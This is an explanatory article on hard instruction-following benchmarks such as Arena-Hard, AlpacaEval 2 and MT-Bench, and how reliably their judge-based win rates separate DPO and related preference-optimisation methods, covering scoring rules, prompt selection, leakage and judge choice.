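# Hard instruction-following benchmarks and how well they separate preference-optimisation methods

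## What is being compared, and how a test of it works

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. It starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has then been trained on example requests with good answers. The developer gathers pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair marked, and adjusts the model to produce answers more like the better ones.

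Researchers have published many preference-optimisation methods, and the usual evidence that a new one beats earlier ones is its score on an instruction-following benchmark. Such a benchmark typically consists of a few hundred fixed prompts, a baseline model's answers to them, and a judge, which is a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. The score is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's. Hard benchmarks use only demanding prompts, because when any model can satisfy a request, the judge has little basis for preferring one answer over the other.

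A claim that one method beats another rests on a difference between two win rates. How strongly that difference supports the claim depends on whether another run would rank the methods in the same order, and whether the difference reflects better answers or only a judge bias towards long, neatly formatted ones.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). People can rate the answers, but in UltraFeedback, a public dataset used for training in many of the papers discussed here, language models rated them.

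Training on pairs needs a rule that links "better" to a number. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every competitor $i$ a strength $s_i$ and derives the chance that $i$ beats $j$ from the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal strengths give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

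In preference training the competitors are answers, and the strength of an answer is its reward. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around the reward model. They showed that the best solution to that penalised problem reveals the reward behind it, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

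$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w) - \beta\, g(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad g(y) = \log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs, and $g(y)$ compares how probable two models make the answer $y$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss holds the new model to the reference. (The reference model belongs to training. It has nothing to do with the baseline model, which appears only in the test.)

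Before the first update the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and every pair has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of $y_w$ and halving that of $y_l$ raises the difference inside the brackets to $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.139$, and the loss on that pair falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round change its weights most, and a pair's effect shrinks as the gap in favour of $y_w$ widens.

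The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one loses more. Weaknesses of this kind have prompted dozens of variants. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by what they change: the preference data, the learning framework (for instance, whether the model generates fresh answers during training), the constraint that ties the model to its reference, or a property of the resulting model, such as the length of its answers. Many variants make only small changes to the formula. IPO replaces the logarithm with a squared distance from a target gap; R-DPO adds a term for the difference in length between the two answers; SimPO drops the reference model and averages the log-probability over the words of an answer. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adjusts $\beta$ during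 training so that the pull does not fade. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the DPO loss for pairs with clearly different ratings and uses ordinary supervised training on the preferred answer where the ratings are close.

A benchmark, however, tests a checkpoint, the saved weights of one trained model, which reflects the SFT model, the preference data and the training settings as well as the loss function. The settings alone can matter more than the training stage. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a model of four billion parameters with plain DPO many times, varying $\beta$ and the learning rate (the size of each update). They scored the checkpoints in Elo points, the chess scale for Bradley-Terry strengths, on which 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. DPO gained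 176 points over the SFT model, which means about a 73% chance of winning a comparison with it. The best settings scored about 295 points above the worst, an 84.5% chance of winning, and the worst checkpoints scored below the SFT model. A new method with well-chosen settings can therefore beat DPO with poor ones even if the change to the loss contributes nothing.

### Why open-ended answers need a judge

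A request for a travel blog post or a plan for repairing a database has no answer key, because very many different answers would be good. Programs that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer are poor at marking such requests, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered it extremely hard to write any rule-based marker for them. Tests that do have an answer key, such as multiple-choice tests, don't measure what preference training changes. In the same paper, the untuned LLaMA-13B was competitive on conventional benchmarks with Vicuna-13B, a version of it fine-tuned for conversation, but people often did not prefer LLaMA-13B's open-ended answers.

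People can judge such answers, but this is slow and expensive, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether a strong language model could replace them. They collected about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with the human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result made judge models credible, but the study compared models as different as LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. Two checkpoints trained from the same SFT model with slightly different losses differ much less, which makes it harder for a judge to tell which is better.

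In single-answer grading, a judge reads one answer and scores it. In pairwise comparison, it reads two and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues warned that scores may miss subtle differences between two models and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison becomes impractical with many models because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and ten models already make 45 pairs. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline avoids this, since each new model then needs only one set of comparisons.

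### One prompt, from answer to win rate

In an invented example, a user writes, "Our orders table contains duplicates because the payment service sometimes sends a notification twice. Write a query that keeps only the earliest row for each order, and explain how to prevent new duplicates." A DPO checkpoint writes a correct query and recommends a uniqueness rule on the notification number. The baseline model gives a fuller explanation, but its query keeps the latest row for each order.

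*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which the judge sees the prompt and both answers without the models' names. The judge first writes its own solution, then chooses one of five verdicts: a tie, or either answer being slightly or much better. A second call presents the same answers in the opposite order, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. The two verdicts can differ. For example, the judge might find the DPO checkpoint's answer much better in the first order and slightly better in the second.

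Arena-Hard scores these verdicts by counting a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one win, and a tie as half a win for each side. The DPO checkpoint therefore gets four wins on the database prompt and the baseline gets none. If, on a second prompt, the judge declares a tie in one order and slightly prefers the baseline in the other, the checkpoint gets another half a win and the baseline gets one and a half. Over the two prompts, the checkpoint has 4.5 wins out of 6, a win rate of 75%. If the rule counted only which model did better on each prompt, the same four verdicts would give 50%. The full benchmark repeats this procedure on 500 prompts, which produces 1,000 verdicts for each model.

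AlpacaEval 2 uses no levels. Its judge returns a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100\cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right],$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$ to prompt $x$, and $f$ is the judge's probability. If the judge returns 0.9 on one prompt and 0.3 on the next, the win rate over the two is 60%. A baseline compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into one of 70%.

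A rival method's checkpoint goes through the same procedure and receives its own win rate against the baseline, so the two checkpoints are never compared directly. The Bradley-Terry model, applied here to models rather than answers, can be used to infer how they would fare against each other. If one checkpoint wins 25% of its comparisons with the baseline and the other wins 20%, their odds against the baseline are 1 to 3 and 1 to 4. Dividing the first by the second gives the better checkpoint odds of 4 to 3 against the other, or a 57% chance of winning a direct comparison. This inference holds only to the extent that a single strength describes each model across all opponents and prompts.

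### The benchmarks in use

Most published comparisons use three benchmarks, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1. The table gives their settings as listed in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), whose experimental set-up many later papers copy. The settings for Arena-Hard v2.0, the successor to v0.1, come from *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026).

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline model | Judge | Judge's output | Reported score |
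|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | none | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | a mark from 1 to 10 | average mark |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | probability that the tested model's answer is better | win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | one of five verdicts, in both orders | win rate |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (hard prompts) | 500 | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 officially, GPT-4.1 as an alternative | one of five verdicts, in both orders | win rate with style control |

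The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Style control removes the estimated effect of length and formatting from a score.

The benchmarks differ in the kind of prompts they use as well as the number. MT-Bench has ten handwritten questions in each of eight categories, including roleplay, coding and the humanities. AlpacaEval 2 covers everyday requests to a chatbot. Arena-Hard v0.1 consists mostly of technical problems that an automatic filter picked from Chatbot Arena. The hard prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0 are split almost evenly between coding (253) and mathematics (247).

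Method papers from 2026 still use the older settings, even though GPT-4-0314 dates from March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. Pang and colleagues report MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 together, as do *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) and *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026). Qu and colleagues and *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) pair AlpacaEval 2 with MT-Bench, while *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) pairs it with Arena-Hard. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses AlpacaEval 2 for its main results. Researchers keep using the old version of Arena-Hard largely because they want to compare their results with published ones. *S-SPPO* (2026), for example, gives consistency with the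 method it builds on as the reason for using v0.1.

The choice of benchmarks affects what a reader can learn. In Qu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, two DPO variants, SimPO and ε-DPO, and their own method all score 6.9 on MT-Bench. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are 19.7%, 19.6% and 22.7%, respectively. The three-point gap may be noise, but MT-Bench shows no difference at the reported precision.

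Papers can report results on the same benchmark while using different judges or baselines. Pang and colleagues replaced the judge with GPT-4.1 on all three benchmarks to save money, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses GPT-4.1 as the judge on AlpacaEval. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* uses the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B. The Apertus developers also used open-weight judges when they tuned DPO, and they warn in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that scores are comparable only within a table. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) instead changes the baseline to GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613, and makes clear that its win rates cannot be compared with earlier ones against GPT-4 Turbo.

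Such effects can be large, as results for one much-used checkpoint show. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, released the resulting model, and reported a length-controlled win rate of 40.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Pang and colleagues generated new answers with the released model, kept GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and obtained 19.5%. The new answers may account for part of this 20.8-point drop, which is more than four times the 4.4-point lead that Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO over DPO on the same starting model.

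## Choosing prompts that are hard enough

Many of the prompts people give chatbots are too easy to show a difference between two models. Many first-time visitors to Chatbot Arena type "hello" or something similar. In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) found so many repeated prompts, mostly greetings, that capping the most common ones at 25 occurrences removed about 8.6% of all votes.

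Experts can write harder questions, but their time is expensive. Li and colleagues give the example of GPQA, a set of about 500 graduate-level multiple-choice questions that cost more than $120,000 to produce. Their tool, BenchBuilder, automatically picks demanding prompts from what ordinary users have asked. They used it to make Arena-Hard v0.1.

### From 200,000 prompts to 500

Li and colleagues began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. They then sorted the rest by topic. An embedding model converted each prompt into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts of similar meaning. UMAP shortened the lists while keeping similar ones close together, and HDBSCAN identified dense groups among them. This produced about 4,000 topics, which a language model named.

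GPT-4-Turbo then scored every prompt from 0 to 7 by counting how many of seven qualities it had. Li and colleagues kept a prompt only if it scored at least 6 and its topic averaged at least 5. The rule about averages removes topics in which nearly every prompt is trivial, such as greetings (average 2.7) and questions about US presidents (3.2), along with any prompts in them that scored well. More than 500 topics remained. Li and colleagues drew 250 of them at random and took two prompts from each, so a popular topic contributes no more prompts than a rare one.

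*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the launch announcement by LMSYS, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, gives a stricter rule of 250 topics, each with an average score of at least 6. That rule would exclude two of Li and colleagues' example topics, physics problems (average 5.0) and image processing (5.5). Anyone who rebuilds the set should check which cut-off the code applies.

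Li and colleagues estimate that scoring 200,000 prompts of 250 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) cost about $500, at $10 per million tokens. This estimate leaves out the scoring instructions, which are longer than the average prompt, and the explanations the annotating model has to write, so the real cost was probably higher. With the open-weight Llama-3-70B-Instruct as annotator, the same calculation gives $45.

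### Scoring a prompt on seven qualities

The table lists the seven qualities and the labels that language models gave to three real prompts from Chatbot Arena. One user asked "what is cake" and another asked "Who was the president of the US in 1975". A third asked for exact quantities to mix a nutrient solution at home for growing lettuce in water.

| Quality | What the annotator looks for | Cake | President | Lettuce |
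|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | a well-defined output | no | yes | yes |
| Domain knowledge | command of a particular field | no | yes | yes |
| Complexity | several components or levels | no | no | yes |
| Problem-solving | working out a solution, beyond reciting facts | no | no | yes |
| Creativity | an original approach | no | no | no |
| Technical accuracy | a precise and correct answer | no | yes | yes |
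| Real-world application | a practical use | yes | yes | yes |
| **Score** | | **1** | **4** | **6** |

The lettuce prompt passes with 6 labels, and the reasons for them can be inferred from the request. The user wants a specific output, a recipe with amounts. Writing it takes knowledge of plant nutrition, and the model must work out a mixture that balances several nutrients rather than recite a fact. A wrong quantity could kill the plants, and someone intends to use the result. Only the creativity label is missing, because the recipe has to work but doesn't need to be novel. The question about the president also has a correct answer, but almost any model knows it, so two models would usually tie.

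To check the scoring, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro label 200 prompts and treated the majority label as correct. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the majority 85.6% of the time. This figure seems to count individual labels, with seven per prompt. If so, GPT-4-Turbo differed from the majority on about one label per prompt, which is enough to move many prompts across a cut-off of 6. The reference labels also came from models rather than people, so the check would miss any error that all four models share.

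Some easy prompts made it into the released set, including "How can you remove duplicates from a list in Python?" and an arithmetic problem about how long it takes to walk 40,000 steps at a given pace. More typical requests are for a graphics program that blurs an image, a proof that a cubic function is continuous, or help with an industrial moulding machine whose pump runs without building up pressure. EvalScope's *ArenaHard*, a page in the documentation of an evaluation toolkit, gives an average prompt length of 406 characters and a range from 29 to 9,140.

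The 250 topics also cover subjects unevenly. At least ten have "Python" in their names, and a request for a study plan for Java programming came from a topic that the language model had named "Philosophy & Theology Reviews". Sampling equally from every topic keeps any single topic from dominating, but a subject that fills many topics is still sampled more often.

### Evidence that selection helps

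A high score is useful only if stronger models beat weaker ones by more on high-scoring prompts. Li and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7 and compared three pairs of models on them: GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B-chat, Claude 3 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, and Mistral Large with Mixtral 8x7B. In all three pairs, the gap in win rate widened as the score rose. Li and colleagues pooled neighbouring scores, so each win rate is based on about 100 prompts and could be off by up to ten points in either direction by chance alone. The consistent trend across the pairs is therefore better evidence than any single win rate.

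Human votes show the same effect, which suggests it isn't just an artefact of the judge. Li, Chiang and Dunlap had Llama-3-70B-Instruct label more than a million Chatbot Arena prompts, then recalculated the human ranking using only prompts that scored 6 or more. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was roughly level with GPT-4-0314 on English prompts overall but well behind it on the hard ones.

Li and colleagues also compared whole benchmarks. They ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found 185 good topics with more than 4,500 prompts. They took two prompts from each of the best 125 topics to make Wild-Hard-Auto, and compared it with 250 random prompts from WildChat. They also compared Arena-Hard with two random samples of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts. The table gives each benchmark's separability, which is the share of model pairs whose confidence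 intervals do not overlap, and its Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. The correlation is 100% when the two rankings match exactly and near zero when they are unrelated.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Separability | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-Hard-Auto | 250 | 86.7% | 91.5% |
| Random WildChat prompts | 250 | 75.6% | 45.5% |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | 80.5% | 94.7% |
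| Random Chatbot Arena prompts, sample 1 | 500 | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| Random Chatbot Arena prompts, sample 2 | 500 | 76.3% | 72.5% |

(For the three Chatbot Arena rows, the judge saw each pair of answers in one order only.)

Selecting prompts improved separability modestly and the ranking a great deal. The WildChat percentages fit a comparison of ten models, which form 45 pairs. If so, Wild-Hard-Auto separated 39 pairs and the random prompts separated 34. Li and colleagues also report a measure that adds a point for each pair that a benchmark confidently ranks in the same order as Chatbot Arena and subtracts one for each pair in the opposite order. Wild-Hard-Auto scored 88.6% and the random prompts 36.4%, which implies that Wild-Hard-Auto ordered all 39 of its pairs as Chatbot Arena did, while the random prompts matched it on 25 pairs and reversed 9. One plausible reason is that both answers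 to an easy prompt are often correct, so the judge chooses by length or layout instead.

For somebody choosing between two DPO variants, a confident ranking in the wrong order is worse than no ranking, because it leads them to the inferior method. The experiments provide little evidence about such close comparisons, since the models in them ranged from Vicuna-33B to GPT-4 Turbo. LMSYS also warned that using language models to select prompts could bias the selection, but the choice of annotator does not seem critical. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored the prompts, the resulting benchmark separated 84.4% of pairs among ten models, against 68.9% and 64.4% for two random sets.

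BenchBuilder looks only at the prompt and never checks whether models actually differ on it. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a test of safety, security and privacy, takes the more direct route. Its developers first run models on a pool of candidate items and then choose the set $D$ that maximises

$$J(D) = \sum_j \lambda_j f_j(D),$$

where the four terms $f_j$ measure difficulty, separability, diversity and novelty, and each $\lambda_j$ is a weight. Separability has the largest weight, 5.0. The obvious attraction is that every chosen item has already told some models apart. But items that separate the models used in the selection need not separate others, and an item can divide models for reasons unrelated to what the test is supposed to measure. *SSP-Bench* treats validity as a separate requirement for this reason.

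### Pooled, handwritten and user-supplied prompts

AlpacaEval has no comparable filter. Its 805 instructions come from the test sets of five earlier projects, which *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) lists as Self-Instruct, Open Assistant, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Vicuna and Koala. Pooling these sets gives variety with almost no effort but doesn't select for demanding prompts, so AlpacaEval contains more prompts that two good models will both answer well than Arena-Hard does.

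Writing MT-Bench's questions by hand gave exact control over what to cover and allowed an equal split between categories, which BenchBuilder would not have produced, but it also kept the set small. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) used one open-weight judge to compare Qwen3.5 models of different sizes on several benchmarks. On AlpacaEval and both versions of Arena-Hard, the score rose with every step in size from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and the confidence intervals did not overlap, but this pattern did not hold on MT-Bench.

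WildBench resembles Arena-Hard in taking difficult tasks from real users, but it can also report a mark for each model's answers, so its result need not depend on beating one baseline. (IFEval and IFBench avoid the judge altogether, with instructions that a program can check.)

### Arena-Hard v2.0

By November 2024 the strongest models had little left to gain on v0.1. OpenAI's o1-mini had a win rate of 92.0% without style control on the leaderboard in LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* code repository. Version 2.0 replaced the prompts and the baseline. It has 750 prompts from Chatbot Arena: 500 hard ones, such as open-ended software problems, mathematics questions and logic puzzles, and 250 requests for creative writing. The creative prompts have a separate baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

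Percentages on the two parts are therefore not comparable, but the model rankings are, and they differ considerably. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) ranks the same models on both parts, with 30 entries in each ranking. Google's gemma-3-27b-it comes 27th on the hard prompts, with 12.0%, and joint 13th on creative writing, with 68.8%. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini comes 5th on the hard prompts and 18th on creative writing. A paper that reports an "Arena-Hard v2.0" score without naming the part therefore leaves out important information.

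A translated version, m-Arena-Hard, extends the benchmark to 23 languages. Its own v2.0 has 498 prompts in each.

### What the filter leaves out

With a cut-off of 6 out of 7, a prompt can lack only one quality. A request for a short story usually lacks both problem-solving and technical accuracy, so it fails even if it is demanding. One of Li, Chiang and Dunlap's examples, which asks for the opening of a story about a man with an iPhone who ends up in 1930s America, scores 3. Creativity has little influence on which prompts pass. In a sample of 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, 17.9% had six or more qualities but only 0.2% had all seven, so nearly every prompt that passed lacked exactly one. In the published examples that score 6, the missing quality is always creativity.

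Li and colleagues acknowledge that the seven qualities may favour technical subjects. The creative-writing part of v2.0 partly corrects this, but many papers still use v0.1. A training method that mainly improves tone, fiction or everyday advice could raise scores on AlpacaEval 2 and show no improvement on Arena-Hard v0.1, and both results would be accurate for the kind of prompt each benchmark uses.

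Arena-Hard v0.1 also consists entirely of single requests in English, so it can't show whether preference training has made a model worse at keeping track of a conversation. MT-Bench's follow-up questions are better suited to that. Arena-Hard v2.0 may cover more languages, since *RLBFF* (2025) describes Arena-Hard's prompts as multilingual. Results in one language do not carry over to others. In Lushtaku and colleagues' tests on m-Arena-Hard v2.0, Olmo-3-7B had a win rate of 20% in Chinese but only 3% in Polish and in Ukrainian, against the same baseline model. Translated prompts also keep only what the original users asked, so they can't add what Polish or Ukrainian speakers would have asked.

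### Prompts that leak into training data

The Arena-Hard prompts are public, along with many models' answers and the judge's verdicts, so any of this text can end up in later models' training data. A model that has seen a prompt with a strong answer may reproduce that answer without being able to solve a new problem of the same type, and its win rate then overstates its ability.

LMSYS knew of this risk and said in April 2024 that it hoped to update Arena-Hard frequently, but version 2.0 did not follow until 2025. In the sample of 75,000, about 13,400 prompts (17.9%) scored 6 or more, and Wild-Hard-Auto used only 250 of more than 4,500 candidates, so a shortage of prompts can't explain the delay. A more likely obstacle is that researchers want to compare their results with published ones, and switching to new prompts would mean rerunning all the rival methods.

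Lushtaku and colleagues treat every prompt collection in their library as open to leakage except ComparIA, a French government website where people compare chatbots. Its data grow continuously, so an evaluator could in principle test a model only on prompts written after its training ended.

Leakage matters less when the methods being compared use the same training data. If two checkpoints start from one SFT model, train on the same preference pairs and differ only in their loss, both have had the same exposure to the test prompts. Leakage may raise both win rates, but it gives neither loss an obvious advantage. The risk is greater when a paper introduces new preference data together with a new method. LMArena has released large sets of Chatbot Arena conversations, and preference pairs built from them could overlap with Arena-Hard's prompts. A careful author would search the training prompts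 for the 500 test prompts, including close rewordings, before reporting a score.

### Prompts that are too hard for small models

Research on preference optimisation mostly uses models of about seven to nine billion parameters, because they take little compute to train. A benchmark can be too difficult for models of this size. If the baseline's answer is better on nearly every prompt, a real improvement may never change the judge's verdict. Lushtaku and colleagues' results for small open models, all scored by the same judge, show this effect (95% confidence intervals in brackets).

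| Model | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51% (46–55) | 13% (10–15) |
| SmolLM3-3B, with reasoning | 24% (20–28) | 4% (3–6) |
| Tiny-Aya-Global, 3.35B | 20% (17–23) | 2% (1–3) |
| Apertus-8B | 13% (10–15) | 2% (1–3) |

Tiny-Aya-Global is clearly ahead of Apertus-8B on v0.1, but the two have the same score and interval on v2.0. The change of prompts only partly explains this, since v2.0 also has much stronger baselines. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model, scored 63.3% with style control on v0.1 and 9.2% on the hard prompts of v2.0, but the baseline and the judge had also changed.

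Such compression can hide differences that another benchmark shows. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports scores for ten models that AI agents built. Eight score between 3.3% and 5.9% on Arena-Hard v2, including three at exactly 4.9%. On WildBench, where scores can be negative, the same three score −13.4, −16.3 and −17.5. The WildBench gaps could still be noise, but they give researchers a difference to test with more prompts, which the tied Arena-Hard scores do not.

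Despite its difficulty, v2.0 can be useful for small models, since it separated the sizes in the Qwen3.5 family. But those models differ far more from one another than two DPO variants do. A researcher can easily check whether a prompt set suits a project by running the SFT model on it before any preference training. If that model wins only one or two comparisons in a hundred, an easier set such as v0.1 will probably show more clearly which training method works better.

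## Choosing and instructing the judge

The same two sets of answers can produce different win rates with a different judge or different instructions. Anyone running a comparison therefore has to decide which model judges, what it should look for, which verdicts it may give and how to turn those verdicts into a win rate.

### The judge's instructions

Arena-Hard's judge follows a fixed set of instructions, which Yorke reprints in full. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares both answers with it and corrects any mistakes. Next it considers whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise. If the prompt is ambiguous, asking for clarification counts as more helpful than guessing. Creativity matters only when the task needs it. Finally, the judge looks for important information missing from either answer, then gives its verdict.

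Asking the judge to write its own answer first makes it work through the problem before it reads a confident but wrong solution. But if the judge's own answer is wrong, it may mark down a correct one for being different.

A program then extracts the verdict from each of the judge's 1,000 texts, two for every prompt. Yorke's version takes the last label in each text, because a judge may mention several verdicts before giving its final one.

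### From verdicts to a score

The table shows invented verdicts on a DPO checkpoint for four prompts. The win columns use Arena-Hard's weights (3 for a strong preference, 1 for a slight one, 0.5 to each side for a tie). The last column scores the five possible verdicts from −2 (the checkpoint is much worse) to +2 (much better) and averages the scores from the two orders.

| Prompt | First order | Second order | Wins for checkpoint | Wins for baseline | Average verdict |
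|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | much better | slightly better | 4 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 2 | slightly better | tie | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | slightly better | slightly worse | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | much worse | much worse | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| **Total** | | | **6.5** | **7.5** | **0** |

Under Arena-Hard's rule, the checkpoint has 6.5 wins out of 14, or 46.4%. If strong preferences counted once, like slight ones, it would have 4.5 out of 8, or 56.3%. The extra weight on the two strong losses in prompt 4 moves the checkpoint from ahead of the baseline to behind it. LMSYS chose this weighting so that a big loss would lower a model's score more than a small one, and found that it helped tell models apart.

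Other scoring rules give different results. Yorke treats the five verdicts as equally spaced, which gives the checkpoint 50%. Counting only which model did better on each prompt gives two wins, a tie and a loss, or 62.5%.

The scoring rule matters for real models too. A Stanford database of judgments from LMArena's benchmark uses equal spacing and gives the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo an average of 68.5%. LMSYS lists the same model at 82.6%. If both figures come from the same judgments, the scoring rule accounts for the whole 14-point gap.

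To produce its published scores, Arena-Hard also fits a Bradley-Terry model and converts each fitted strength back into a win rate against the baseline. When every model is compared only with the baseline, this win rate equals the weighted share of wins, which is 46.4% in the example. The two can differ once the fit includes a correction for length and formatting.

AlpacaEval 2 gets more detail from a much shorter reply. Its judge answers with a single token, "m" or "M", each standing for one of the two answers. The win rate is calculated from the probabilities the judge assigns to these tokens before producing one. If the judge, in separate comparisons, gives 55% to one checkpoint's answer and 65% to a rival checkpoint's, both would win under a simple verdict, but AlpacaEval 2 records the difference. The drawbacks are that the judge writes no solution of its own before deciding, and that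 the method works only if the judge's provider reveals token probabilities.

Scoring answers one at a time, as MT-Bench does, often conflicts with comparing them directly. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had thirteen judges do both. On answers from six different models, GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement between the two methods, at 77.7% of pairs. It also had the highest agreement on answers from a single model, but at only 41.5%. One likely reason is that two similar answers often get the same score. Comparisons between DPO variants are more like the single-model case.

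### How much the choice of judge matters

Li and colleagues scored the same twenty models on Arena-Hard v0.1 using four judges separately and a pair of judges combined. Agreement again rises with confident rankings that match the human voters' order and falls with confident rankings that reverse it.

| Judge | Agreement with human ranking | Separability | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.9% | 87.4% | 93.2% |
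| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 83.7% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.6% | 81.6% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together | 91.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |

The four single judges separate similar shares of model pairs, but Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B agree far less with human voters on how the models rank. High separability is therefore not enough to recommend a judge. The ensemble is best on all three measures, though its lead over GPT-4 Turbo is small. Of the 190 pairs formed by twenty models, the ensemble separates 170 and GPT-4 Turbo separates 166. The ensemble also needs twice as many judge calls.

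LMSYS compared individual verdicts to find out why Claude 3 Opus did worse as a judge than GPT-4 Turbo. Claude rarely rated an answer "significantly better" and treated errors in code and mathematics as minor even when they ruined the result, whereas GPT-4 Turbo penalised such errors heavily. The judges also sometimes applied different criteria. On a coding question, for example, Claude might favour the answer that taught the user more, while GPT-4 Turbo might favour the more practical one. Even so, about 80% of their verdicts were identical or one step apart on the rating scale.

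A lenient judge raises the scores of weak models because strong losses count three times as much as slight ones. Suppose a model gets slight wins in 30% of its judgments and loses the other 70%. Its win rate is 0.3 / (0.3 + 2.1), or 12.5%, if all its losses are strong, but 30% if a more lenient judge rates them as slight. This probably explains much of the gap between Yi-34B-Chat's scores of 23.1% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 46.6% with Claude 3 Opus.

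Agreement with people is also an imperfect test of a judge. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliability (getting the same result when a measurement is repeated) from validity (measuring the intended thing). They argue that agreement with human scores is weak evidence of validity, because researchers have collected those scores with inconsistent definitions and vague instructions.

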